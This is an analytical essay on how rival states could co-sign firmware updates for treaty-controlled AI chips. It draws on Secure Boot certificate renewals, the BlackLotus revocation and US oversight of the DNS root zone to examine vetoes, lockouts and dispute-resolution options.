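All the 2011 certificates had expired by November 2026, according to Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026). PCs with only the old certificates still start because, as a Microsoft employee explained on Microsoft's forum, the firmware ignores expiry dates. However, Microsoft no longer signs anything new with the old keys. A PC can still accept the replacement certificates after the deadline, so a maker that signs late can update its machines.

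### Why some machines are stuck

A maker may be willing to consent but unable to. Hughes said that at least one maker had lost the private half of a platform key. That maker can't sign a new exchange key for the PCs that depend on the lost key.

A leaked platform key causes the opposite problem, because anyone who has it can give consent in the maker's place. According to Eclypsium, a firmware security company, makers left test keys marked "DO NOT TRUST" in more than 813 models, and the keys later leaked.

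Makers also stop supporting old products. Eclypsium reports that two older generations of Dell's PowerEdge servers won't get a firmware update with the new certificates because their service period has ended. Other machines don't have enough firmware storage. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes a customer's complaint that HP had quietly removed some laptops from its list of supported models after finding this problem.

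Some failures have no settled explanation. Another administrator told HP and Microsoft in July 2026 that roughly 700 HP laptops had accepted the new allowed-list certificates but not the exchange key. HP's staff suggested fixes, but the key still did not install on a test machine running the newest firmware.

An administrator with two stuck Lenovo models described the same problem on Microsoft's forum. Both models' platform keys had been on Microsoft's list since May 2025, which means Lenovo had signed. This counts against another user's guess that Lenovo had lost its platform key. The problem was probably in Lenovo's firmware or in Microsoft's distribution of the signed keys.

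Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reported in July that Microsoft itself had blocked a Secure Boot update on devices where it was failing. Windows now displays a message on these PCs saying either that updates are paused while Microsoft and its partners work on a known fault, or that the hardware or firmware cannot take the automatic update.

Virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one, have simulated firmware with its own keys and lists, so updating the real computer does not update them. For these machines, the company that supplies the simulated firmware takes the place of the PC maker. In March 2026, a customer on Microsoft's forum was still asking what progress Microsoft had made with VMware, one of the main suppliers. Microsoft also warned that updates might fail on Hyper-V, which is its own product, so another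 company's reluctance could not explain a failure there.

No maker objected to the new key in any of these cases. Makers had no reason to prefer the old one, but some had lost keys, ended support or shipped firmware that had never undergone a key change.

A PC's owner can sometimes get round a missing signature by replacing the machine's keys. One contributor to Microsoft's forum spent two weeks creating a new platform key, exchange key and allowed list for an old Dell workstation, then loaded them through its firmware settings. On an AI chip covered by a treaty, the same freedom would let a state replace its rivals' keys with its own and approve any firmware it liked. Designers would have to prevent owners from replacing the keys, so the owner of a chip stuck without a signature would not have this remedy.

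### What a stuck PC loses

A PC without the new certificates starts normally and still receives ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). A guarantee processor that locks when its firmware expires is different, because it stops working. Secure Boot on the PC also still blocks boot programs already on the revoked list. But the PC can't receive new revocations or repairs to its boot program, so it gradually becomes less secure.

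The 700 HP laptops lose only part of this protection. They have the new Windows certificate, which Microsoft could add without HP's signature, so they can run a repaired Windows boot program. But they lack the new exchange key, so Microsoft cannot make them reject the flawed version, and an attacker with administrator rights could reinstall it. Similarly, if a firmware repair leaves the anti-rollback counter unchanged, an attacker could reinstall the flawed firmware.

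Microsoft revokes boot programs often enough for this to matter. A contributor to Microsoft's forum counted 431 revocations for the most common type of PC processor, including 173 for Microsoft's own boot programs. There are far fewer separate flaws, because one flaw can force Microsoft to revoke many versions of a program. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (July 2026) reported that Microsoft had dealt with 11 signed boot programs that had provided a way around Secure Boot since 2013. If Microsoft revokes such a program using only the new exchange key, stuck PCs will continue to trust the program.

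### BlackLotus and the risk of a revocation

Microsoft can revoke a flawed boot program without its maker's signature and has good reason to do so, but it has sometimes taken years.

BlackLotus is malware that takes control of a PC before Windows starts. According to Eclypsium, it replaces the Windows boot program with an older version that has a known flaw and a valid signature, then switches off disk encryption and other protections. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2023, but PCs also had to revoke the older version, a step Microsoft left administrators to start manually.

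Microsoft's reason was that many working systems still depended on the old boot programs. Recovery disks, installation disks and servers that start other computers over a network all contained copies. Once a PC had applied the revocation, it could not start from any of them, and wiping its disk would not undo the change, because the list of revoked programs is stored in the firmware. Microsoft released the measures in stages and said it would not enforce them automatically before January 2026, more than two and a half years after the patch.

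PC firmware was also unreliable. Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Secure Boot 2023 updates are failing across some PCs* (2026) called the Secure Boot ecosystem messy and fragmented. In tests by one of the site's writers, some Asus motherboards applied the revocation list only if the user temporarily switched off Secure Boot.

The 2026 renewal showed that the fear of disabling machines was reasonable. According to Windows Latest, an administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops told HP that forcing the new certificates onto a test machine sent it into disk-recovery mode every time. Microsoft also warned that a PC already using the new boot program would no longer start if someone reset its firmware to factory settings that lacked the new certificate.

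A co-signer of a treaty device could raise the same concerns in good faith and ask for another month of testing. A hurried repair that locked a tenth of a country's AI chips could do more damage than anything the flaw had allowed. But Microsoft had to allow for thousands of combinations of hardware and firmware, whereas the guarantee processor would have a single design, so a delay of years would be much harder to justify.

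### The US government and the internet's root zone

When someone opens a web address ending in .fr, their computer may first have to find out which servers hold the records for .fr. The root zone lists those servers for every top-level domain. In 1998 the US Commerce Department required Network Solutions, the American company that kept the master copy of the root zone, to get the government's written approval before changing it.

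If the operator of .fr later wanted to move to a new server, it sent a request to ICANN, the non-profit organisation in California that coordinates domain names. ICANN checked that the request was genuine and that the new server worked, then passed the request to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its procedures, then authorised the change. Verisign, which had taken over from Network Solutions, edited the master file and distributed it to the organisations that run the root servers.

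The NTIA described its role as procedural, and there is no public record of it refusing a change that ICANN had recommended. The best-known case of American pressure came before ICANN had made a recommendation. In June 2005 ICANN's board voted to negotiate a contract for .xxx, a domain for pornography. That August, after thousands of people had complained, a senior Commerce official asked ICANN to allow more time for objections. ICANN rejected the proposal in 2006 and again in 2007, then approved it in March 2011. The NTIA authorised the addition, and .xxx entered the root zone the following month.

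Other governments had also objected to .xxx, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the American letter caused. But when ICANN read the letter, it knew that the same department would have to authorise the domain, so the department's veto could have influenced the decision without being used.

Changes to the system itself also needed the NTIA's consent. In September 2008, ICANN and Verisign proposed competing plans for signing the root zone, so that computers could detect forged entries. The NTIA asked for public comments that October, and the signed zone went into full use in July 2010. Engineers needed much of that time to design and test the signing system, so the dates don't show how long the approval alone took.

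Many governments disliked the arrangement despite the NTIA's record, because the United States had the formal power to keep another country's domain out of the root zone and they had to trust it not to use that power. China, Brazil and Iran were among those that wanted an international body to take over. The United States announced in June 2005 that it would keep its role. At a UN summit in Tunis that November, governments agreed that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain.

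American courts were another worry. People who had won judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks tried to seize its .ir domain through ICANN, and their case lasted until an appeals court rejected it in August 2016.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in 2013 increased the pressure on Washington. In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role but would not accept a replacement led by governments. Its contract with ICANN expired on October 1, 2016, a day after a federal judge in Texas rejected an attempt by four American states to stop the handover. Verisign has since made the changes without any government's authorisation.

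### When a signer gains from the flaw

Neither the PC makers nor the Commerce Department gained from the problems that needed their consent to fix. HP does not profit when its customers' laptops trust a flawed boot program, and the United States had no use for an out-of-date entry for .fr. The rarity of refusals in these two systems is therefore very weak evidence about whether a state would consent to fixing a flaw that it was using to evade limits on AI training.

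The innocent failures would also occur in a shared root of trust, and that state could use them as excuses. It could say that it had lost its key, that the update failed on its older chips, or that it needed more time for tests. The Lenovo case suggests that such claims would be hard to check, since users had a public list of signatures and still could not tell why the new key had failed to install. The parties could remove some excuses by requiring backup keys, testing each update together on every version of the hardware, and promising to support every chip for as long as it remained in use.

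They would also need to watch stuck devices more closely than the PC industry does. The owner of a PC that cannot receive revocations is usually the person most at risk, and so has a reason to repair or replace it, but the owner of an AI chip may want to keep its flawed firmware.

The root zone had safeguards that a chip would lack. Its contents are public, so anyone could have noticed an improper change, and Verisign could have reversed it quickly. The organisations that run the root servers, some of them in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, also used the master file by choice, so they could have switched to a different file if the United States had deleted a rival's domain. A state cannot switch co-signers if their keys are in the fuses of its AI chips.

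Governments objected to an American gatekeeper even with those safeguards, so rival states are unlikely to accept a single gatekeeper for their AI chips. They could not settle such a dispute by abolishing the authorisation step, as the United States did, because the co-signers' approval stops one state from installing a hidden command on another's chips.

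## What happens when a party refuses to sign

The rule that protects each state from a hidden command also lets any of them block a repair. Few researchers have worked out what should happen then. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by international agreement. Four include kill switches and three include licences that a chip must keep renewing, but the comparison doesn't cover how the parties would settle disputes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. It gives the lowest rating, "speculative", to requiring several parties' cryptographic approval before a training run can start. Nobody has built a prototype of this mechanism, and what to do when a signatory does not respond is unresolved. The flexHEG proposal gives the most detailed answer so far.

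### The basic update rule

Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement in which every co-signer must sign each new firmware release. A clock inside the device tracks the release's lifetime, which might be three months, and the device locks if the owner has not installed a newer release before it ends. A smaller group of co-signers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current release.

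The lifetime forces owners to install updates they might prefer to ignore. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about a month for the first releases, so that the parties can fix early bugs quickly, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. The parties might have to shorten them again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. Without the extension, a failed negotiation would lock every chip.

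Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the device periodically needs a new signed licence that sets the oldest firmware version it may run. Someone can carry the licence into a data centre with no outside connection. The device could measure the licence period by counting its own working cycles instead of using a clock, but then an owner could switch chips off to save their remaining cycles for later. Chips with the flawed version might sit in a warehouse for a year and still have two months of use left.

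Both versions rely on permission that expires. Petrie and colleagues explain that a command to stop would be unreliable, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command.

### A disputed patch, week by week

Suppose the co-signers are the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states that share one key. New firmware needs all three signatures and an extension needs two. Version 9, which contains the imagined flaw in the signature check, begins a 13-week lifetime in week 0.

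| Week | What the co-signers do | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | China reports the flaw and submits version 10, which repairs it | All of them run version 9 |
| 6 | China and the bloc sign version 10, but the United States asks for more tests | Nobody can install version 10 |
| 10 | The United States offers to sign if China opens two more data centres to inspectors | Nobody can install version 10 |
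| 13 | China and the bloc extend version 9 by 13 weeks | They keep running, with the flaw |
| 26 | The extension ends | They lock unless the parties sign version 10 or extend version 9 again |

By week 6, American engineers have read the patch, so the United States knows about the flaw even if it had not found it independently. China has a finished repair that it cannot install on its own chips. Attestation helps neither side much, because an owner who had exploited the flaw could probably make a chip report that it was running an ordinary copy of version 9. Until the dispute ends, the parties would have to rely on inspections.

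In week 13, China must either let every chip lock, including its own, or sign an extension that keeps them all running with the flaw.

The prospect of such a dispute also affects whether China reports the flaw. If the United States signed in week 6 and everyone installed the patch at once, the exposure window would be two weeks. In the one-year model, with a rival certain to exploit the flaw, China should then stay silent only if it believes the chance that the United States already knows about the flaw is below 0.29. If the window instead lasts from week 4 to week 26, that threshold rises to 0.67.

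### Ways to exploit a refusal

Aarne and Petrie warn that expiry dates could let a co-signer extract excessive concessions. The state that would lose least from a lockout has the most leverage. Suppose one state would lose 10 units of value for each week of a lockout, and another only 2 because it has a large stock of older chips without guarantee processors. The second state could threaten a two-week lockout, in which it would lose 4 units and the first would lose 20. The first state would be better off making any concession worth less than 20 units to avoid the lockout. With three-month lifetimes, the second state could make such a threat four times a year.

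An extension that the other co-signers can sign by themselves removes this threat. In the example, the United States cannot lock China's chips, because China and the bloc can always extend version 9. The United States can still demand concessions in return for signing the repair.

The danger is greater if a state has found a flaw that lets it bypass the restrictions on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that it could then refuse to sign anything and wait for its rivals' chips to lock. This works only if the flaw lets the state bypass the expiry date as well as the other restrictions. The imagined flaw allows this because an owner can use it to load firmware that never expires. If a flaw only let the state forge attestations, its own chips would lock along with everyone else's.

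The power to lock a rival's chips can make a flaw worth using when it otherwise would not be. Suppose a state that breaks the agreement has a 0.7 chance of winning the race while its rival's chips still work. With the main values in Aarne and Petrie's game, the expected value of breaking the agreement is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.95, so the state does better to cooperate. If locking the rival's chips raises its chance of winning to 0.9, the expected value rises to about 1.22, and the state does better to break the agreement.

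No extension rule solves this problem with only two co-signers. As with timestamps, requiring both signatures lets either state lock the other's chips by refusing to sign, while requiring only one lets either state keep flawed firmware running without the other's consent. Three co-signers allow a majority rule, but two could still refuse to extend and make demands of the third.

A state that is secretly using the flaw would object to version 10 but gladly sign every extension of version 9. It would look cooperative because it was keeping everyone's chips running.

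Critics suspected Britain of wanting a similar power when it proposed that some technology companies tell the government before making certain technical changes. Just Security's *Changes to UK Surveillance Regime May Violate International Law* warned that the government could use this notice to ask companies not to patch security gaps it relied on for surveillance. Apple said Britain could try to "secretly veto" new protections for users worldwide, 9to5Mac reported. CDT's *Experts Letter on IPA Amendments* (2024) also objected to a plan to stop companies from making technical changes while they disputed a government order. The UK Government replied that the notification process did not let it delay or prevent a change, though it could use other legal orders to intervene. These warnings about what the law might allow do not show that Britain blocked a patch.

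A state can also sign an update promptly but delay installing it. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that waits until its rivals have installed stricter firmware, when only its own chips can break the new rule. Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but they would create more work for operators and more opportunities for co-signers to refuse.

Secretly extending the old firmware has the same effect as installing the update late, and a state falsely accused of it would struggle to prove its innocence. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove that a party signed something by showing the signature. Proving that it did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key.

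### What a refusal reveals

Suppose China thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the United States is using the flaw. China expects the United States to refuse the patch with probability 0.8 if it is using the flaw, and 0.3 if it is not. The chance that the United States is using the flaw and refuses is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The chance that it is not using the flaw and refuses is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. After a refusal, China's estimate of the probability that the United States is using the flaw therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4.

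The probability that the United States is guilty has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the United States is still more likely to be innocent. If China left the agreement on this evidence, there would be a 60% chance that it was making a mistake.

A refusal to sign is weak evidence that a state is hiding something, because an honest state can also have good reasons to refuse. The patch may fail on some of its chips, or the rival that wrote it may have hidden something in it. Microsoft hesitated for years over the BlackLotus revocation, even though it had designed the revocation itself.

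Joint testing would remove some of these reasons and make a refusal more informative. If an innocent state refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 0.2 to 0.8. But a guilty state would know how its rivals would interpret a refusal. It could sign the patch and then install it late, or occasionally refuse harmless updates so that refusing the important one would look normal.

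These calculations also cover only what the United States was doing before it saw the patch. A state that first learned how the flaw worked from the patch might raise an honest objection in week 6 and start using the flaw in week 8.

### Keeping the chips running during a dispute

A majority extension prevents a lockout but leaves the flaw in place. The parties could limit how long it remains by making each extension shorter than the last, perhaps four weeks, then two, then one. This would pressure them to settle, but it would also bring back the deadlines that a state could exploit.

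Another remedy is a fallback mode, which Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset and compare to a bill of rights. When its firmware or licence expired, a chip would still allow a short list of uses instead of locking. It could run anything as part of a cluster too small to be dangerous, as well as particular workloads that the authorities had already signed as safe, such as answering questions with an approved model. A state that refused to sign could then interrupt its rivals' development of new AI models but not most of their everyday use of AI.

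Aarne and Petrie think a good fallback mode might make extensions unnecessary. It might also persuade some states to give up their veto over new rules, because a state that disliked a rule could let its firmware expire and use the fallback. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

The fallback would be hard to design. Chips would have to confirm that their cluster's links to the outside were too slow for the cluster to join a larger one. The authorities could never withdraw their approval of a workload, even if a model they had signed as safe later proved dangerous. A cruder scheme, which Ansari attributes to RAND, cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. This scheme would avoid judging which workloads are safe, but it would also stop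 most everyday uses.

A fallback mode also wouldn't protect against the imagined flaw. A chip in this mode must still be able to accept new firmware to return to normal, so it needs the faulty signature check. The owner could use the oddly formatted file to escape the fallback.

The parties could instead agree that rules may only become looser. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, and note that the parties could achieve it by not forcing anyone to update. Owners would then install an update only if it gave them more freedom. Since no firmware would expire, refusing to sign would not threaten anyone's chips. But owners could also decline any patch that took a freedom away, including the repair of the imagined flaw, which would remove their ability to evade the rules.

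A ratchet would also prevent the parties from adding restrictions when they learned of a new danger, so they would have to start with very strict rules and relax them over time. Aarne and Petrie suggest encouraging updates by having chips with newer firmware share advanced models only with chips that can prove they have it too. This would have little effect on a state that was secretly training its own models.

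### Getting the patch approved

An independent third co-signer could break the deadlock under a 2-of-3 rule, but then neither rival would have a veto. The parties might instead accept a referee who only decides whether an objection to a security patch was reasonable. Britain has a comparable procedure for companies that dispute a surveillance order. A judge and a technical board consider the case, and the board has equal numbers of members from industry and from the agencies that use surveillance powers, plus at least one from neither. The UK Government's *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025) allows 180 days for the review, about twice the lifetime of a firmware release in Aarne and Petrie's example. A referee for urgent patches would have to decide within days.

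Approval by default would avoid the need for a referee. A co-signer that did not object within 14 days would be treated as consenting. A lost key or an official on leave could then no longer block an update, but a state could still block one by openly objecting, unless the agreement also limited the grounds for objecting.

Default approval also has a technical weakness, because the device's owner controls which messages reach it, including objections. A state could write an update that removed the limit on training runs, load it onto its own chips and block every objection, and the chips would accept the update after 14 days. To prevent this, the device could require a signed statement from an outside body that no objection had arrived, but that body would then have much the same power as a referee.

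A third approach is a fast track for urgent repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might require a smaller one. The parties could also accept fewer signatures for patches that only remove functions, on the theory that such patches have less room for a hidden command.

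The repair for the imagined flaw seems to qualify, because it rejects some files that the old firmware accepted and changes nothing else. The device is small enough that a computer might be able to prove this. The proof would have to show that the old firmware accepts every file the new one accepts, and that both handle those files the same way.

But removing a function can do a lot of damage. A patch that removed the limit on training runs would leave every chip unrestricted, and one that rejected too many files could make a rival's chips reject the licences they need to keep running. The fast track would therefore have to exclude changes to the limits, the licences, attestation and the update process itself. The imagined flaw is in the update process, so its repair would go back to the slow track.

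### Who decides that a patch is only a security fix

Any rule that makes security patches easier to approve must define what counts as one. British law exempts patches from its notification requirement and defines them as changes that fix a defect in installed software and leave the software's "intended functionality" unchanged. The UK Government's *Notices regime code of practice* adds that extra encryption would not qualify, even though it can make a product more secure.

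Rival states could easily disagree about what their shared firmware was meant to do. A state that wanted to keep the imagined flaw might claim that the odd file format was a deliberate feature for recovering broken chips. A detailed specification signed by every party would settle many such arguments, because any departure from it would count as a defect. The specification would not help if it contained the mistake itself, since the repair would then change what the parties had agreed to.

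The parties could at least keep security fixes separate from changes to the rules. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from functionality updates where technically feasible. A similar requirement would prevent a state from attaching a controversial restriction to an urgent patch and blaming its rivals for the delay.

An outside laboratory could do the certifying. NIST, the US standards agency, helps run a programme that certifies encryption products, with a faster procedure for updates that respond to a published flaw or fix a security bug. atsec's *Zen or the art of FIPS certificate maintenance* describes this procedure under an older version of the standard. A laboratory repeated the relevant tests and sent in an updated report, and the agency waived its fee to encourage patching. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had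 changed, the product needed a full new evaluation.

A numerical limit like this reduces room for dispute, but a hidden command can fit in a few lines. The older fast procedure also applied only to flaws in the official public catalogue, and publishing a flaw in the shared device before its repair would show everyone how to attack it. The largest difference is that NIST advises users to patch without waiting for the new certificate, while a jointly governed chip would not accept the patch until the co-signers had signed it. The rivals would also have to agree on a laboratory. If each insisted on its own, either laboratory could block the patch.

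Reproducible builds, in which the same source code and tools always produce an identical file, would remove one reason for refusing to sign. Each co-signer would compare the finished file with its own build, so none could object that something might have been added.

A matching file doesn't show that the source code is harmless. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in the release files of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Two people who built the program from those files in the same way could have got identical copies containing the backdoor. If every co-signer uses the same compromised compiler, their copies will match too. They could guard against this by building the compiler with several unrelated compilers and comparing the results.

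A reproducible build cannot show why an author made a change. Rival engineers can make one another justify each choice when they design the device together, but an urgent patch may leave only a few days for such questioning.

### The case for keeping the veto

A state could understand all these dangers and still want a veto because it fears a hostile update more than a delayed repair. In the one-year model, a state loses about 15 if a flaw stays open for another 20 weeks and its rival is certain to exploit it. Suppose the loss would be 200 if a hostile update disabled the state's chips at a critical moment. The veto is then worth keeping if giving it up would raise the chance of such an update in the same period by more than about 8 percentage points. A government facing a hostile alliance might well estimate a larger increase.

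Some researchers see the need for consent as an advantage. Aarne and Petrie suggest, under the heading "Embracing Veto Power", that the power to stop everyone's chips could be desirable because AI development would then continue only while all the major parties agreed to it. They think this could be justified for a technology that might threaten humanity's existence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that slow down or stop without continuing approval, and compares sharing control over them to distributing a veto. It adds that smuggled chips would be useless to anyone who couldn't get the approval.

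Who gains from a veto depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Aarne and Petrie observe that if every co-signer must approve a new restriction, the party most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. Adding co-signers makes this worse, because one of them is likely to be more willing to take risks than the rest. If the chips lock whenever the parties fail to agree, the most cautious party has the advantage instead. If an extension needs only one signature, the party most willing to take risks regains the advantage, because it can keep the old rules in force.

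*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting the development of AI that would surpass humans at every mental task. It would begin with a council of only the United States and China, and argues that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to changes. But if the two disagreed about a patch, no other member could break the tie.

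A state may also stop the chips for reasons unrelated to safety. A country that is behind in AI would gain from halting the leader, and could describe its refusal as caution. Ansari expects that many states would not accept any single authority that could disable their chips remotely, and notes that nobody has designed a shared version in detail.

Aarne and Petrie think a veto over everyone's chips would be most workable if chips for developing AI were separate from chips for using it. The veto would cover only the development chips. The chips for using AI would always run in the restrictive fallback mode, so a dispute between governments would not interrupt the critical systems that depend on AI. The arrangement would fail if a state could use a flaw in the fallback mode to train new models on these chips, and its rivals could not force it to install the repair.
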